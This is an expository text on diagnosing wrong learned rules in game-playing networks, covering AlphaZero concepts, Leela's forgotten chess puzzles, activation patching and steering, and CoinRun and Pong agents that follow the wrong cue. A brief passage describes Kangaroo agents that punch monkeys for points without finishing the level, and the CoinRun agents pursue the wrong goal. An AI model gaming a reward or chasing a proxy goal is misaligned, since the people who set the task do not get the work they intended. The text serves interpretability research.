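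In one puzzle, a grandmaster made the natural move of developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The seemingly wasted move drew the pawn forward, which weakened the protection around Black's king. In one line, White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved.

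By ordinary chess principles, this sacrifice looks at least as bad as NeuroChess's early queen moves. Players learn to value a queen at nine points and a knight and bishop together at six. A tester who judged moves by these principles would count both the sacrifice and the early queen moves as errors. The tester can tell them apart only by working out what the opponent can do next.

Another concept involved giving up material to gain space, sometimes while leaving the king in the centre. Schut and colleagues report that one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle of this kind before studying the concept, but missed AlphaZero's move in a later one. There, the grandmaster rejected a pawn advance because Black could use a rook to hold on to extra material. AlphaZero treated the rook as badly placed there and kept pushing the pawn. The researchers suggest that people give king safety more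 priority than AlphaZero does, and that this concept may need more examples.

The higher scores may not come entirely from learning the concepts. After seeing several surprising solutions, a grandmaster might start looking for surprising moves. The researchers considered this possible, though they expected it to matter less for players who routinely look for unusual ideas. All four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's concepts, so the study had no comparison group that practised on other difficult puzzles. Because there were so few participants, the researchers called the study a proof of concept.

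The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero, not the quality of the moves. If AlphaZero had a misconception, a grandmaster who learned it would have scored higher. The three filters might not have removed the misconception either, because a program can learn a false rule late in training, another network can learn to copy it, and the rule may well be absent from human games. The main reasons to trust the concepts are AlphaZero's strength and the lines of play that people can check. Such checks matter most for a concept that conflicts with human practice, because it could be either a discovery or an error.

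### Making a program choose through concepts

Probes don't show whether a program uses the concepts they find. Researchers could instead build a program that has to use its concepts. In *Prism* (Pravetz, 2026), a program for Go on a small 7×7 board first reduces each position to one of 64 concepts and then chooses its move from the concept alone.

The concepts are groups of positions that a trained network represents in similar ways. K-means, a standard clustering method, finds the centre of each group, and each new position is assigned to the group with the nearest centre. A second network, the policy, receives only the group's number, so it rates moves the same way for all positions in a group, even if the stones are in different places.

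To test whether the concepts controlled play, Pravetz took 500 positions and replaced the concept in each with five others in turn. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials. The policy had no other information about the position, which makes this rate less surprising. The result mainly shows that different concepts often lead to different moves. It can't show whether a concept corresponds to anything a Go player would recognise.

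Pravetz also measured how much each concept mattered for winning. Whenever a given concept came up, the program played a random legal move instead of its usual one. It played 500 games for each concept against GnuGo, a standard Go program. These are the results for the most important concept and the most common one:

| Concept | Share of positions | Win rate with its usual move | Win rate with random moves |
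|---|---|---|---|
| C16 | 15.4% | 100% | 51.8% |
| C47 | 33.0% | 100% | 90.6% |

C47 came up twice as often as C16, but playing random moves when it came up lowered the win rate far less. How often a program uses a rule is therefore a poor guide to how much its results depend on that rule. A large fall in the win rate shows only that the usual moves were much better than random ones, and they could still have been far from the best.

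A misconception might show up as the opposite result, in which the program does better with random moves. Pravetz reports this for three concepts and suggests that they encode poor patterns of play. These concepts would be good candidates for closer study, but this result is hard to reconcile with the baseline win rate of 100%, which could not have risen.

GnuGo was also a weak test on such a small board. Two other versions of the program applied the same preferences to every position and won 97–98% of their games. A program that ignores the board can evidently beat this opponent, so Prism's 100% win rate doesn't show that its moves were sound. Someone looking for misconceptions would need a stronger opponent or an exact solution of the positions.

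The concepts would also need descriptions. Prism only numbers its groups, so a person would have to look through the positions in C16 to work out what they have in common, if anything. The groups also depend partly on chance. When Pravetz repeated the clustering from different random starts, the results scored only 0.21 on a measure of agreement where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Another measure, which is less affected by positions near the edge of a group, gave 0.59. A fault that seems to belong to one concept might therefore be spread over several in another run.

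Reducing a position to one of 64 concepts can also create errors that the original network did not have. In the video game Breakout, the same method cut the score from 15.1 points per life to 0.3, no better than random play. The concepts did not include the direction of the ball, so frames that required opposite moves could be assigned to the same concept. In Go, Prism beat GnuGo about as often as the program without concepts did, but it could have made many new mistakes and still won that often against GnuGo. A tester who found a misconception in such a program would have to check whether the original network had it too.

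## Testing whether a suspected rule decides the move

Thrun could connect NeuroChess's early queen moves to its training because the moves disappeared when he changed the mix of games. But retraining changes many of a network's rules at once. A more direct test is to weaken only the suspected rule in the trained network and see whether the move changes, as it should if that rule decides it.

Sandmann and colleagues ran such a test on Leela's policy, using the puzzles from the first section whose solutions appear in the middle layers but not in the output. They first checked whether the network still looked ahead in these puzzles. Then they proposed a rule that could be overriding the solution and weakened that rule.

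### Reading a move from every layer

The Leela network in this study is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. It holds 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. Each layer adds its output to these activations and rescales them. After layer 14, a small network called the policy head turns them into a probability for each legal move.

Sandmann and colleagues used a logit lens to find out which move the network favours at an earlier layer. They set the outputs of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling, and passed the result to the unchanged policy head. Other versions of the logit lens train a decoder for each layer to reproduce the final output, but such a decoder would tend to obscure the disagreements with that output that the researchers were looking for.

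In one puzzle, Black can capture on f1 with the queen and force checkmate. These are the probabilities of that move and of two queen retreats:

| Read after | Queen takes on f1 | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% | 0.3% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Layer 14 (the output) | 5.8% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

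The network gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture and a 98.9% chance of losing after the retreat to c8.

An early layer can favour the right move for a poor reason. Layer 0 gave 98% of its probability to the queen's four captures, so it probably favoured the right one just because it was a capture. By layer 12, the other three captures had fallen to about 6% combined, which is better evidence that the network had singled out the move that forces mate.

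Policies read from the middle layers also play much worse overall. In a tournament between policies from different layers, layer 12 had an Elo rating of 1356, layer 13 had 1670 and the full network had 2268. The last layer therefore adds about 600 points, even though it makes the network miss some puzzles that earlier layers solve.

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the right move is the favourite at some earlier layer but not at the output. They started from about 900,000 puzzles on the chess site Lichess and kept the forgotten ones that met these conditions:

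- The solution is at least three moves long, counting each player's turn as one move.
- A weaker Leela network gives the first move a probability below 5%, so the puzzle is hard, and gives the opponent's reply more than 70%, so the reply is fairly obvious.
- The full network gives more than 50% to each of the player's later moves once it reaches those positions, so it knows how to continue.

This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. For comparison, the researchers used similar filters to collect 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. In 44% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first at layer 13 and lost first place only in the last layer. In the others, it lost first place earlier.

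Other Leela networks of various sizes also forgot puzzles. It is less clear how common this is in other chess programs. *Decoding Chess Mastery* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2024) found that the early layers of a different chess transformer already picked out moves that its final layer ranked highly. In Leela's network, by contrast, the move rankings have little in common with the final ranking until about layer 12.

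### Did the network calculate the solution?

The output could be wrong because the network failed to look ahead, or because it looked ahead successfully but something else outweighed the result. To find out which, Sandmann and colleagues repeated three tests from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), which found that the same network's policy takes future moves into account even without a search.

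In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates on the third move by moving a rook to h4. If the network considers the rook move when choosing the knight move, the activations for h4 should affect that choice even though the rook has not moved there yet.

The researchers tested this with activation patching:

1. They took a puzzle and made a "corrupted" copy with one small change, such as an added pawn, that made the right move much less attractive to the network.
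2. They ran the network on both positions and recorded the activations.
3. They ran it on the original puzzle again, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the corrupted copy.
4. They measured how far this lowered the log odds of the right move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

The researchers chose changes that had a large effect on the full network and little effect on a weaker one, because such changes are more likely to affect a calculation than a simple rule of thumb.

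At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect of patching any unrelated square averaged 0.55.

The second test was an ablation. A transformer passes information between squares through attention heads, each with 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares. Jenner and colleagues found a head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. They set the weight for that pair of squares to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

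A probe was 92% accurate at predicting where the third move would land, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues used only difficult puzzles that the network solved, so their results do not show that it looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of look-ahead up to the seventh move, although they were faint at that distance. Cruz also found evidence that the network considers more than one line of play. The results varied a lot with the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, as happens when a player sacrifices a piece.

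Cruz also found that probes could predict the opponent's replies, but patching those squares had little direct effect. Patching can miss effects that are spread over many parts of the network, so it helps to use both tests.

In the forgotten puzzles, the same tests gave similar results:

- **Patching.** Sandmann and colleagues counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. This was true of 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they used.
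- **Ablation.** Removing the single weight in layer 12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In the puzzle with the capture on f1, the right move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.
- **Probes.** They predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves.

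The network was therefore still looking ahead in most of these puzzles, and what it found still raised the probability of the right move. This does not prove that look-ahead had made the right move the favourite. To test that, the researchers removed the weight in layer 12 and read out the move at layer 13, using 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move was the favourite at that layer. The right move stopped being the favourite in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they removed all the head's other weights instead. Also removing the matching weight from a head in layer 13 raised the 29.9% to 44.4%.

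These percentages are minimums, because the information can also take other routes. But in more than half of the puzzles the network still ranked the right move first, and in some of those it may have done so for a simpler reason, such as a general preference for checks.

The evaluation was also largely sound one move later, nearly always rating the position after the right move above the position after the policy's move. But before the right move was played, it gave the player only a 21.6% chance of winning on average, compared with 75.6% afterwards. The low estimate makes sense as a forecast of results, because a player who usually misses the winning move will often fail to win. Sandmann and colleagues averaged the evaluations after every legal move, weighted by the policy's probabilities, and got 23.0%, close to the 21.6% forecast directly.

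### From lost solutions to a suspected rule

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution requires the player to give up material at some point, and in 68.3%, the policy replaces the right move with a quiet one. In one puzzle, the probability of a rook sacrifice that wins the opponent's queen fell from 82.7% at layer 10 to 31.6% at the output. The probability of a king move, which had stayed below 1% through layer 10, rose to 53.0%.

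The high share of sacrifices comes partly from the filters. When Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that were hard for the weaker network, the share in which the first two moves land on the same square rose from 47% to 83%, mainly because of sacrifices. A comparison with solved puzzles is therefore more informative than the 87.3% alone.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers put too much weight on safety. To check, they measured how each layer's choice of moves would change a concept c, such as the safety of the player's king:

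preference for c = Σ π(m)·Δc(m)

π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and Δc(m) is the value of c after the move minus its value before. The sum covers all legal moves, so the result is the average change in c if the program picked its moves at random with those probabilities. The values of c came from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, which McGrath and colleagues had used to study AlphaZero.

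Here is an invented position with three legal moves. King safety is in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn.

| Move | Change in king safety | Probability at a middle layer | Probability at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | −40 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary capture | −10 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| King retreat | +20 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

At the middle layer, the preference for king safety is 0.7 × (−40) + 0.2 × (−10) + 0.1 × 20 = −28. At the output, it is −4 − 1 + 16 = +11. The policy moves 39 centipawns towards a safer king between the two layers.

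The researchers calculated this for 10,000 positions from games between chess programs. From about layer 11 onwards, the policy increasingly chose moves that protected its own king and reduced the opponent's threats, and put less emphasis on making threats and exposing the opponent's king.

This fits the hypothesis, but playing strength also rises sharply over the same layers, and a better player would reject more attacks because many of them fail. The measure also covers only one move ahead. A sound sacrifice can look dangerous immediately after it is played, and a policy that avoids bad sacrifices will appear to favor safety whatever the actual cause. The researchers had to change the preference to find out whether it was preventing the network from finding solutions.

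### Weakening the rule

For each concept and layer, Sandmann and colleagues looked for the direction in the activations that would most increase the output's preference for that concept. They calculated it from the positions in computer games, without using any puzzles. They then steered the network by adding a multiple of that direction to the activations of every square:

h′ = h + α·L·v

Here h is the activations of one square, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and L is the average length of the activations at that layer. A positive α strengthens the preference and a negative one weakens it. For example, α = −0.5 pushes the activations against the preference by half their average length.

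They tested each direction on 10,000 general puzzles, of which the network normally solved 88.6%. To avoid picking a value of α that suited the test puzzles by luck, they chose it on a random half of the puzzles and measured the solve rate on the other half. They repeated this 200 times.

Weakening the preference for reducing the opponent's threats at layer 13, just before the output, worked best, raising the solve rate to 92.4%. When the researchers let the procedure choose among all the concepts and layers, it picked one of the four safety-related concepts every time, and in 180 of the 200 trials it picked threat reduction at layer 13. Fifty random directions did much worse, so the improvement did not come merely from disturbing the network.

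With α held at −0.5, steering fixed 519 of the 10,000 puzzles and broke 129. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles, excluding the few that also appeared among the 10,000.

This is much stronger evidence than the pattern of lost sacrifices, because the researchers changed the suspected preference and the moves changed as they had predicted. Further support came from steering at layer 2, an early layer, where increasing the preference for exposing the opponent's king gave a solve rate of 92.1%. In the forgotten puzzles that this recovered, the probability of the right move changed little through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared at the last layer, so the intervention had mostly stopped the last layer from replacing the right move with another.

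But steering also fixed 34.4% of the puzzles among the 10,000 that no layer had solved, compared with 62.4% of the forgotten ones. Given the total of 519 fixes, these percentages imply that about 240, or nearly half, were in puzzles that no layer had solved. In those puzzles, steering must have helped the network find a move that had not been the favourite at any layer.

The choice of test positions is a more serious problem. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a change that simply favoured such moves would raise the score even if a concern for safety had not caused the mistakes.

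Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each of 31 concepts separated captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the other candidate moves. Steering with concepts that separated them well tended to recover a larger share of forgotten puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45. All four safety-related concepts worked better than this relationship would predict, though the safety of the player's own king did so only slightly.

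So a bias towards forcing moves probably explains part of the improvement, but not all of it. A harder test would use positions where the only good move is a quiet defensive one. If the steered network began to miss many of those moves, steering would have replaced one bias with another. The 129 broken puzzles show that giving safety less weight leads to some mistakes, and it could lead to more in ordinary games, where fewer positions contain a winning sacrifice.

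Stockfish's concepts are also only proxies for the features the network uses. The network may rely on some other feature that overlaps with threats and king safety, and the researchers did not identify the computation that overrides the solution. They ran the steering and look-ahead tests on only one network, although they had found forgotten puzzles in several.

### Was the training target wrong?

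A network can also choose the wrong move because its training rewarded that move. Leela's policy, like AlphaZero's, learns to match how often a search visits each move. If the search avoided sacrifices, the policy would have learned its target correctly, and the error would be in the target.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore ran the training search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings used to generate the network's training data. On average, the right move received 93.1% of the visits, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the training target would have favored the right move in nearly all of them.

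Sandmann and his colleagues guided their searches with the current network, but Jenner and colleagues report that it learned from searches guided by an earlier one. Those earlier searches might have missed more of the solutions, which leaves a gap in this test. The margin is so large, though, that the training target is unlikely to explain most of the mistakes.

Sandmann and his colleagues think that the positions probably never appeared in training, and that the network applied a preference that works well in more common positions. A comparison of the last two layers supports this. In the forgotten puzzles, the last layer lowered the median probability of the right move from 26.2% to 15.9%, and layer 13 was closer than the last layer to the training target in 77.5% of cases. In the solved puzzles, the last layer raised the median from 46.9% to 79.5%, and layer 13 was closer in only 7.3%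 of cases, which could explain why training kept the last layer's behaviour.

The preference for safety meets most of the criteria for a misconception. The network learned it, and in these puzzles it leads to moves that are known to be wrong. It is harder to say how systematic the error is, because the researchers selected the forgotten puzzles for containing it. It would be better to measure the error rate across all positions in which a sacrifice wins and compare it with the rate in positions won by other means. The policy was not always confident, either. In the puzzle with the capture on f1, it gave its top move only 37%. Across the forgotten puzzles, it gave an average of 16.9% to the right move, 28.3% to moves that led to roughly equal positions and 27.0% to moves that lost.

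Search corrects nearly all of these errors. The researchers ran the complete Leela program with its normal policy, and again with the policy read from layer 13. The table shows how often it played the right first move:

| Positions searched | Forgotten puzzles, normal policy | Forgotten puzzles, layer 13 policy | Solved puzzles, layer 13 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
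| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

The 0% in the first row is a result of how the researchers chose the puzzles. On solved puzzles, the normal policy scored at least 99.98% at every level of search.

Search can recover the solution because the evaluation usually scores the winning position correctly once the search reaches it. The policy's mistake mainly delays the search in getting there. Leela found about three quarters of the forgotten solutions after searching eight positions with the layer 13 policy, but needed about 32 positions to find as many with the normal policy.

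## Wrong cues in video-game agents

Leela's search can make up for a bad policy, but most video-game agents (programs that learn by acting in a game) have no search. A neural network takes the pixels on the screen and picks an action, such as "jump" or "move left", and training adjusts the network to earn a higher score. If the network reacts to the wrong thing on the screen, nothing later in the program corrects the action.

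Training by reward can't separate two features that always appear together. Suppose a coin is worth 10 points and always lies at the right-hand end of each level. An agent that heads for the coin and an agent that runs to the right earn the same score on every level. If the game gave the 10 points for reaching the end instead, the rewards in every training game would be unchanged, and so would the adjustments to the network. Which rule the network learns depends on which is easier for it to pick up.

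The confounding was milder in NeuroChess's database, where grandmasters' central queens were usually but not always safe. In the coin game, even a million more levels of the same kind would include no exceptions to the wrong rule. Researchers also tend to test agents in their training environment, where the wrong rule works perfectly.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a game of this kind, the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The game generates a new layout for every level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

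The agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The page *coinrun videos* shows a similar agent dodging monsters on the way. The game eventually times out and the agent scores nothing.

The success rate alone would have made this hard to notice, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper describes it as plausible that the standard agent did better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

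As a baseline, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agent missed the coin slightly less often than this baseline predicted, so the coin may have had a small influence on it.

The error became much rarer when the researchers moved the coin in just 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000 of the 100,000. If an agent that runs to the end collects 55% of the moved coins, it loses an average of 4.5 points on those levels, or only 0.09 points per level over the whole training set. This small loss was evidently enough to reduce the error, perhaps because going for the coin didn't lower the agent's score on the other levels.

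In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level, and this was enough for it to collect coins anywhere. But Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in or near the upper right corner. That agent kept using the location as a cue until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

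Training levels also have to vary in the right way. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on different numbers of levels in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). Agents trained on 100 levels finished over 99.9% of them but only 62–64% of new ones, so they had partly memorised the levels. Agents trained on 100,000 levels finished about 99.3% of new ones. This rules out memorisation, but it doesn't show whether they had learned to seek the coin, because the new levels also had it at the end.

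### A wrong goal or a wrong method

Langosco and colleagues call the CoinRun error goal misgeneralization, meaning that in a new situation the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. Their slides for a talk illustrate a capability failure by changing the contrast of the picture.

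NeuroChess's early queen moves came from a wrong rule about how to reach the right goal, which was winning. The CoinRun agent, which habitually ran right, is better described as having the wrong goal than as having a wrong rule about where to find coins. An agent that was looking for coins should turn towards one in plain view, but this agent usually ran past it.

A faulty reward is a different problem from a wrong cue. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the Atari game Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey. Punching monkeys earns more points than climbing, so agents learn to stay at the bottom and punch. One type of agent averaged 2,777 points, close to the human score of 3,035, without completing the level. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, had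 a reward that correctly described the task and scored badly on it.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test for a wrong goal. For a path τ that an agent takes, it compares two probabilities:

- p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path if the agent is heading for some goal, averaged over the possible goals.
- p_dev(τ) is the probability of the path if the agent only follows fixed reactions to what it observes, averaged over the possible sets of reactions.

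If p_agt is higher but the agent earns little reward, it is pursuing the wrong goal. In a trial on a 20×20 grid, the test gave a 99.99% probability that the agent had a goal when its paths led efficiently to the goal's old position, and 6.7% when its paths wandered at random until they met a memorised route. These cases were unusually clear because the researchers had written rules to produce the paths, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games.

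In CoinRun, researchers tested whether the agent had learned to move right or to go to the wall at the end of the level. Because both goals produce the same behavior in normal levels, they made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, so "move right" was the better description of its goal.

The agent's evaluation function had learned to predict a reward at the end of the level, even when there was none to collect. Its score was highest just before the wall and fell after the agent had passed through. In a separate test on 950 images, the score was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. This is a misconception about a clearly defined class of positions, but it doesn't explain why the policy took the agent through the wall.

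An agent can learn a cue that matches the reward only imperfectly. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where it scored by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

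Sometimes the training reward fits more than one goal. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line, but nothing in its training indicated whether the colour or the shape mattered. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse and colleagues noticed that the computer opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a 99.6% correlation. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide to where the ball is.

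The researchers found this by building agents with a concept bottleneck, which forces an agent to choose its actions using properties that people have named in advance. (Prism, by contrast, only numbers its concepts.) Their agent works in four steps:

1. An object detector lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours.
2. Fixed formulas calculate relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects.
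3. A small neural network learns to choose actions from this list.
4. A standard algorithm converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is this distance greater than 15 pixels?"

A person can follow the questions in the decision tree that lead to each action. In one Pong position, the tree's action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball.

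To check whether this mattered, the researchers hid the opponent's paddle while the opponent kept playing. They tested the concept agents and standard networks that learned from pixels. They also trained a guided agent whose input objects did not include the opponent.

| Player | Average score in normal Pong | With the opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 16.4 | No better than random play |
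| Concept agent | 17.2 | No better than random play |
| Concept agent without the opponent | 17.5 | Still able to play |
| Human | 14.6 | – |
| Random play | −20.7 | – |

In normal Pong, the three agents' scores differed by no more than the variation between runs, so nobody could have told from the scores which agent was sound.

Hiding the paddle couldn't deprive the guided agent of any information, so its design partly guaranteed its success in that test. Its score in the normal game is more informative, because it shows that an agent can win without knowing the opponent's position. According to Delfosse and colleagues, it wins with steep shots that are hard to catch. The researchers also removed some other concepts, such as colour, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the paddle's effect, but colour is unlikely to matter in Pong.

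Hiding the opponent also makes the picture unfamiliar, and an agent might fail for that reason. A second version of the game avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but stopping it after it returns the ball, so its paddle no longer shows where the ball is. If an agent then kept its paddle level with the motionless opponent, that would be good evidence that it was following the wrong cue.

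Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong error a misaligned goal. The agent could equally have learned a wrong method, because lining up with the opponent was a good way of reaching the ball.

A concept bottleneck can reveal only the cues on its list. This list did not include the layout of a maze, for example, which an agent needs in Ms. Pac-Man. The bottleneck also relied on nearly perfect information about the objects from the game's memory. Similar agents that kept the neural network learned about as well with added detection errors as without them in every game except Kangaroo.

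### Reading a saliency map

For an ordinary network, researchers often start with a saliency map, also called an attribution map, which colours the parts of the screen that most affect an output. To make a simple one for the evaluation V:

1. Calculate the slope of V with respect to each pixel, which is how much V changes when the pixel changes slightly.
2. Average the slopes over the pixel's red, green and blue values.
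3. Divide by the largest slope in the picture, blur the result a little and lay it over the screen.

The slope can be misleading if an output has stopped responding to a feature. Suppose V = min(a, 1), where a measures how strongly the network detects a coin. At a = 2, the slope is zero, although the coin has raised V from 0 to 1. Hilton and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, which average the slope as all the activations increase from zero to their actual values:

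contribution of aᵢ = aᵢ × average slope of V with respect to aᵢ

In this example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, so the contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct.

A saliency map can reveal that an agent relies on a wrong cue even when this isn't visible in its play. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus and colleagues (2017) added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in three Atari games to show the action an expert agent would most probably choose. They trained one group of agents to predict the expert's actions with these hints and a control group with random hints. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly.

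That was a favourable test, because the researchers knew what the cue was and it had its own place on the screen. In Pong, the maps highlighted both paddles and the ball, as a person would expect for a good player, but the agents failed when the opponent disappeared. The maps showed that the opponent's paddle was important, but not what the agents used it for.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers used saliency maps and found that their explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. If a map highlights the ball, for example, the agent could be tracking it, predicting where it will land or planning a shot, and the map fits all three explanations. Atrey and colleagues tested such claims by changing the game, and concluded that saliency maps are more useful for exploring an agent's behaviour than for explaining it.

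The CoinRun maps also needed such a test. Langosco and colleagues found that the maps highlighted the wall at the end at least as strongly as the coin, but they couldn't tell from this whether the coin also mattered. Comparing images with and without a coin gave a clearer answer. The maps can also be unreliable about whether an object raises or lowers the evaluation, since dangerous saws sometimes appeared to raise it.

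Hilton and colleagues suggest how this could happen. Suppose the evaluation should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view, and a coin and a long wall always appear there together. These two networks would be equally accurate in training:

| Visible | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall | +1 + 1 = +2 | +3 − 1 = +2 |
| Coin only | +1 | +3 |
| Wall only | +1 | −1 |

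A map would show the wall as positive in network A and negative in network B, even though the two networks behave identically in every training level. A researcher has to show them a coin without a wall, or a wall without a coin, to see the difference in their evaluations.

### Blinding an agent to an object

Researchers can also remove the network's response to an object without changing the game. Hilton and colleagues did this with a CoinRun agent that failed about one level in 200. They applied non-negative matrix factorization to the third of its five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels, to find a few combinations of channels that contributed most to the agent's evaluation. They labelled each combination by looking at the parts of the screen that activated it most. Some combinations responded to coins, some to buzzsaws and some to enemies moving left.

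With these features, the researchers could explain several failures after the fact. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which had no memory, drifted too far towards it in mid-air. In another, the evaluation rose from 95% to 98% for a single frame because the network mistook a curved shape in the background for a coin. The researchers had picked these examples by hand, so they needed a separate test of whether the labels were right.

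They edited the network to ignore one feature at a time. If v is the feature's direction and h the activations at one point of the picture, the edited network uses

h′ = h − (v·h / ‖v‖²)·v

This removes the part of h that lies along v. For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4). Unlike the steering of Leela, this edit changes the next layer's weights, so the feature stays removed.

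The table shows the percentage of levels that each agent failed, by cause. Each result comes from 10,000 levels.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

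Blinding the agent to buzzsaws made it hit them about 34 times as often and had little effect on other failures. This is strong evidence that the feature helped the agent avoid buzzsaws. Blinding it to enemies moving left had a less precise effect. Collisions with those enemies rose about 29-fold, but collisions with enemies moving right also rose eightfold. Hilton and colleagues point out that enemies can change direction, which could explain the second increase.

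Neither edit blinded the agent completely. If the buzzsaw feature had been its only way of detecting buzzsaws, the edited agent should have failed about as often as the original did when buzzsaws were invisible. Failures increased only 39% as much, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them. If a researcher removes the feature that detects a suspected cue and the agent's behavior doesn't change, the agent may still be detecting the cue through another feature.

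Both edits made the agent worse, and Hilton and colleagues left open whether editing could improve an agent. Their maps also marked coins as favorable, which could have suggested that the agent was pursuing the coin, but finding out what it was pursuing would have required moving the coin. Their agent was a different network from the one Langosco and colleagues tested, and it played a slightly different version of the game, so the results don't conflict.

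### From a map to a test

A practical test of a suspected cue has four steps:

1. Read the maps for many frames, including some from failed games, and list the objects that affect the output.
2. State the suspected cue as a prediction that could turn out to be false, such as "The evaluation will be just as high at the end of the level without a coin."
3. Change only that cue in the game. Stopping the opponent's paddle in Pong is better than hiding it, because the picture still looks normal. A similar change to an irrelevant object shows whether any disturbance would have had the same effect.
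4. Measure the action, the evaluation and the score separately, and compare the score with that of an agent that can't use the object at all.

The last step may need many games. The two CoinRun agents collected 59.13% and 55.50% of the coins, a difference of 3.63 percentage points. If each agent played 100 levels, the margin of error on that difference would be about 14 points. Each would need to play about 1,400 levels to reduce the margin to the size of the difference.

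## Correcting a misconception by retraining

Once testers know which positions a program misjudges, its developers can add such positions to its training games, train it against opponents that exploit the error, or start from scratch with a different kind of network.

The right way to retrain a network depends on the cause of the error. Adding positions makes sense if the network could learn the right evaluation but has seen too few examples. Thrun gave NeuroChess more self-play for this reason. Training against opponents also supplies missing examples, and it helps when nobody can list the positions in advance because the opponents find them. Changing the network's design makes sense if the old network could hardly have learned the right rule from any number of examples.

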